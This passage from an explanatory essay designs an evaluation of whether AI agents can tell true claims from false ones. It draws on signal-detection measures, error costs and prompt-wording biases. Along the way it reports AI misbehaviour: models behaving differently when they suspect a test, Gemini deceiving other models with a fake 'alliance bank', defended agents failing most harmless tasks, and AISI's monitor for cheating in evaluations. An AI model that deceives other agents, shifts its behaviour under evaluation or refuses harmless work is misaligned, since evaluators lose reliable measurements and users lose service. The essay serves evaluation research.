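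*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two real models that differ in this way. On a benchmark where models decide whether a request calls for a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) when requests that needed a tool and requests that didn't were given equal weight. But gemma-2-9b rarely used a tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used one for most requests, including many that didn't need it.

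A poor result on each measure needs a different remedy. Dong and colleagues could change a model's criterion without significantly changing how well it told cases apart, either by adjusting its internal activity or by training it to imitate the adjusted version. Training on the correct answers made the model better at telling cases apart and also moved its criterion. A developer could therefore make the trusting agent warier fairly directly, but the wary agent needs to get better at using evidence.

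Defences against malicious text can make a model worse at harmless tasks and more vulnerable to some attacks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which defended models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended model. The defended models were also more vulnerable to attacks that lacked familiar keywords.

### What the mistakes cost

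An agent with a high d′ can still make bad decisions, because d′ doesn't depend on the stakes or on how common lies are. The test should also measure how much more the agent loses than the best policy would with the same evidence.

Suppose again that 90% of sellers with a real notice would forward it on request, at no cost, and that nobody can forge one. The best policy is then to act only on a forwarded notice. The table shows the average loss per message, assuming that each agent accepts the same shares of true and false claims on both platforms.

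| | 10% of sellers make the false claim | 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | $1.38 | $0.60 |
| Trusting agent | $7.28 | $8.25 |
| Wary agent | $8.86 | $5.54 |

When 30% of sellers make the false claim, both agents lose more than the best policy would: the wary agent by $4.94 and the trusting agent by $7.66. The wary agent is the better choice despite its poorer judgement, because its reluctance suits a platform with many false claims. With fewer false claims, the trusting agent does better.

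A developer who can adjust the criterion should still start with the trusting agent. If each agent used the best criterion for the platform with more false claims, and the evidence followed the bell curves assumed in calculating d′, the trusting agent would lose $4.86 per message and the wary agent $5.27.

Small tests can't reliably detect a difference in d′ as small as the one between these agents. Each agent would have to judge about 900 true and 900 false claims before the difference exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. Running each of the 24 combinations 75 times would supply that many, but a strict comparison would leave out the combinations that contain no evidence that could separate true claims from false ones.

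An agent that rejects every false claim causes a different problem, since z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and it used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. With this correction, an agent that accepts none of 50 false claims counts as accepting about 1%.

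### Believing a rule and acting on it

An agent can accept that a rule has changed and still act on the old one. Co and Konuganti studied this in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, using a variant with the same board and notation as ordinary chess, but in which a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess would be a blunder in atomic chess, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the atomic rule word for word.

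The models' moves reduced their winning chances 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rule as under ordinary rules in the same positions. In some transcripts, a model worked out why a move would be bad under the atomic rule and then played it anyway.

Disbelief is an unlikely explanation, because the rule came from the models' own instructions. Co and Konuganti also report in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* that performance collapsed when they removed the rule, so the models had been using it. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of the gap may reflect less practice at atomic chess, but that wouldn't explain why a model plays a move it has just rejected.

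When Co and Konuganti included positions where the two sets of rules didn't conflict in this way, they could no longer detect the effect. The van test should likewise focus on the round-four bid. An agent might sensibly make the same opening offer under either limit, so its first bid is little evidence of which one it is following.

To separate belief from action, researchers could ask the agent how likely it thinks the new limit is to be real and compare the answer with its bid. If it says 90% and then bids as though two more rounds remain, it has failed to act on its belief. If it says 34% and makes its best offer, it has acted correctly, since 34% is above the 27% threshold for making that offer. Asking may make the agent more suspicious, so the researchers should leave the question out of half the runs and see whether the bids differ.

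TERMS-Bench shows that better information may not improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues told agents the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits, but this information closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best strategy.

### Clues in the prompt and the wording

A test prompt that warns of deception may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, but changed d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. The criteria of the trusting and wary agents also differ by 1.19, so a line such as "other agents may lie" could make the trusting agent look like the wary one without improving its judgement. Researchers should run the main test without such warnings and report any version with a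 warning separately.

Some models are also biased towards one answer word. Dong and colleagues tested sixteen models with reversed questions, so that "No" meant acting, and found that four of them had seemed cautious mostly because they were biased towards "No". Half the questions about the van should therefore ask whether the limit is now four, and half whether it is still six.

The wording of a test's claims can reveal which ones are true. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used 17 claims about climate, of which 16 were false, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a claim's truth from the effect of its wording. Using a true and a false version of every message avoids this. Dong and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess the answers from the question text alone. It did no better than chance on unfamiliar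 cases, and a test of rule claims should aim for the same result.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can do most of the scoring from the platform's records and the agent's bids, without a judge. They might still need a judge to read prose, for example to decide whether the agent presented the change in the limit to its principal as certain. PieArena's lie counts show that such judgements can be unreliable, since even the human judges agreed only moderately.

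The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor could still miss cases, they treated its counts as minimums. A judge in the van test needs the same treatment, with hand-labelled examples of both proper and improper reports.

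### Models that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more sceptical than usual, because a false deadline is an obvious trick to include in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Because the models were asked directly, the scores don't show how often they would suspect a test unprompted.

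*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

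Researchers could use the van test to measure the effect by placing the same claims in bare, exam-like games and in long jobs with ordinary emails, paperwork and other purchases. If the agent accepts far fewer false claims in the bare games, results from those games overstate its scepticism. It may also accept fewer true claims there, so researchers should compare how often it accepts true and false claims in each setting.

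### Copies of one model on both sides

When copies of one model play both buyer and seller, they may share habits that another model wouldn't have. In the So Long Sucker games, Gemini used its fake "alliance bank" against other models but never against its own copies, so a test with only copies would have missed that tactic.

Whoever writes a fixed seller's messages can affect the result. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The models showed little preference for transcripts from their own family. If one model wrote the true claims and another wrote the false ones, an agent might respond to the style instead of the evidence. Several models and some people should therefore write messages, and the same writer should write both the true and false versions of each.

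The organisers of MindGames have released a fixed set of strong opponents that make few errors, so that future agents can play against the same ones. A similar set of sellers would make scores in the van test comparable from year to year. But developers could train their agents against these sellers, so the researchers would need to keep some sellers secret and replace them regularly.
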